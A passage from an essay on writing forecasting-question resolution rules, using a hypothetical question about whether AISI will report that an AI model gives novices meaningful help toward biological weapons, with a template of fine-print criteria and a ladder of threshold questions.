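Automation seems more clearly worthwhile for checking drafts. Bosse and colleagues had separate agents rate each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it, and kept only those with the top rating on all three. This helped cut 14,073 drafts to 1,499. The human checker still thought that 3 of the 100 sampled questions needed annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. A writer who uses models this way should vary their instructions. Two copies of Gemini with identical prompts disagreed with each other on 70 questions, but each disagreed with a differently prompted copy on 100 or more. Near-identical readers will tend to make the same mistakes, so kappa will overstate how clear the rules are.

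### Are the rules too long to read?

A fair objection is that nobody will read so many rules, and that they will make the question resolve on something other than what its title describes. Strict rules have misfired before. In a LessWrong discussion, *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one participant cites a Kalshi market on which many traders lost real money, and argues that it is "really really hard" to write unambiguous criteria that also match the headline. They add that if every market needed as much precision as Metaculus requires, many people wouldn't bother writing questions.

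Loose wording also causes problems, but they appear later. In *types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would "regularly" sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant. The dispute went to an arbiter, who had to write the missing rules when the outcome was already visible.

Most of the reading problem has a simple solution. Metaculus suggests moving the tedious detail into fine print, and its checklist asks whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria. It also advises writers to remove any complication that doesn't make the question more insightful. The title of the AISI question already includes "probably" and "meaningful", so it doesn't promise more than the rules deliver. A summary of three sentences can follow it:

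> This question resolves yes if AISI states with a probability above 50% that an existing general-purpose AI model gives novices meaningful help towards making biological weapons. "May", "could" and "cannot rule out" do not count. If AISI publishes no qualifying statement by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2027, the question resolves no.

The fine print below it is the template that a writer can adapt to another body or another risk:

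1. **Source.** AISI or its renamed successor, on its own website, after this question opens. Interviews, news stories, company reports and the AI Biosecurity Lab do not count.
2. **Subject.** The passage must link the help to biological weapons or deliberate biological harm. Tests without safeguards count. Forecasts about future models do not.
3. **Scale.** The document's own, or else the UK Probability Yardstick. Figures override words.
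4. **Probability.** The term's whole range must be above 50%. The attached table covers other wording.
5. **Size.** At least twice the success rate, a task that novices failed without the model, or one of four listed adjectives.
6. **Confidence.** Ignore it beside a likelihood term. Alone, only high confidence counts.
7. **Conflicts.** The more detailed passage prevails. If neither is more detailed and no other publication qualifies, annul.
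8. **Revisions.** Use the text seven days after publication.
9. **New categories.** Apply these rules to the category's definition, not its name.
10. **Purpose.** This question is meant to track whether AISI has concluded that novices can get serious help. Use this sentence only where no other rule applies.

The last item, the writer's purpose, is included because the objection is partly right. No list covers every case, and a resolver who knows the purpose will handle an unforeseen case better than one who has to guess it. The purpose has to be in the criteria because Metaculus resolves questions on the criteria and treats the background section only as context. It also has to rank below the other rules, or forecasters on the losing side will appeal to it whenever a rule goes against them.

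Some outcomes will still feel wrong. If AISI wrote that a model "may dramatically increase" the number of people able to make a biological weapon, many forecasters would think the question should resolve yes, but under these rules it would not. That seems an acceptable drawback in exchange for knowing the rule beforehand.

### Will authors change their wording?

An author may choose a different phrase once the original has consequences. Metaculus's moderator checklist advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well defined. Its examples of poor questions include when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede, and whether any US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. People pressed to make a statement often use vague or softened language, and according to the checklist, even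 broad criteria then tend to produce bitter arguments.

The AISI question is uncomfortably similar to those examples. The question writer has defined "meaningful help", but AISI hasn't agreed to the definition. An AISI author could prevent a yes just by replacing "likely" with "may".

A forecasting question is unlikely to make a safety evaluator reword a finding. There seems to be no documented case of this, and the Manifold question about uplift to people with a high-school education had attracted six traders. Legal advice, national security and relations with AI companies presumably influence the wording far more. The concern would become serious if large sums or regulations depended on the same phrases. An author could then profit from choosing a particular word, and a platform would have to bar AISI's staff from trading.

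A question writer can make evasion harder by including the twofold threshold, because published success rates are more difficult to soften than adjectives. Professional standards also help where they apply. ODNI requires American analysts to explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones, and tells them not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The UK government has a similar rule about explaining changes. An agency bound by such a rule can't go from "likely" to "may" without explaining the change. AI developers have no equivalent obligation, so questions about their statements are more exposed to evasion.

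The effect could also be beneficial, because an AISI author who knows that readers will look up "likely" in the yardstick has a reason to check the yardstick before using the word.

### One question for each threshold

The writer can ask several questions, each with one threshold, instead of putting every decision into a single question. Metaculus recommends something similar for topics that are too vague to resolve directly. For example, it would replace the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power with specific questions about the country's GDP ranking, currency and debt. For AISI, four questions could share the same source, subject and deadline. The third is the question developed above. The sentence numbers refer to the eight invented sentences, and the forecasts are also invented.

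| Will AISI report that a model … | Sentences that count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| may give novices some help, or anything stronger? | 1–7 | 70% |
| probably gives novices some help? | 1–3 | 40% |
| probably gives novices meaningful help? | 1–2 | 20% |
| gives meaningful help, either stated plainly or as at least "highly likely"? | 1 | 8% |

Any statement that counts for one question also counts for those above it, so the gap between two adjacent forecasts is the chance that AISI's strongest statement meets the first threshold but not the next. The forecasts imply a 30% chance that AISI says nothing or reports only negative findings, a 30% chance that its strongest statement is "may" or "cannot rule out", a 20% chance that it goes as far as probable but limited help, a 12% chance that it calls meaningful help probable but goes no further, and an 8% chance of the strongest finding. Readers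 who think "cannot rule out" deserves attention can use the first row, and those who want a firm conclusion can use the last. Having several questions also limits the effect of strategic wording. Changing "likely gives meaningful help" to "may give meaningful help" would flip the second and third questions from yes to no but leave the first at yes.

Metaculus can display such a set on one page as a question group. It scores each question independently and doesn't force the forecasts to be consistent, so the crowd could give the fourth question a higher probability than the third, even though the fourth can't be more likely. Showing the questions together at least makes this mistake easy to notice. The writer should repeat the shared rules in every question, since Metaculus advises against criteria that depend on another question's page.

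Four questions take more of forecasters' time than one but provide less than four times the evidence about anyone's skill. A single AISI report could settle all four on the same day, and a forecaster who happened to guess its contents would get credit four times. For this reason, Bosse and colleagues tried to keep the outcomes of their questions as independent as possible. A platform could also average the four scores and count the average as the score for one question.
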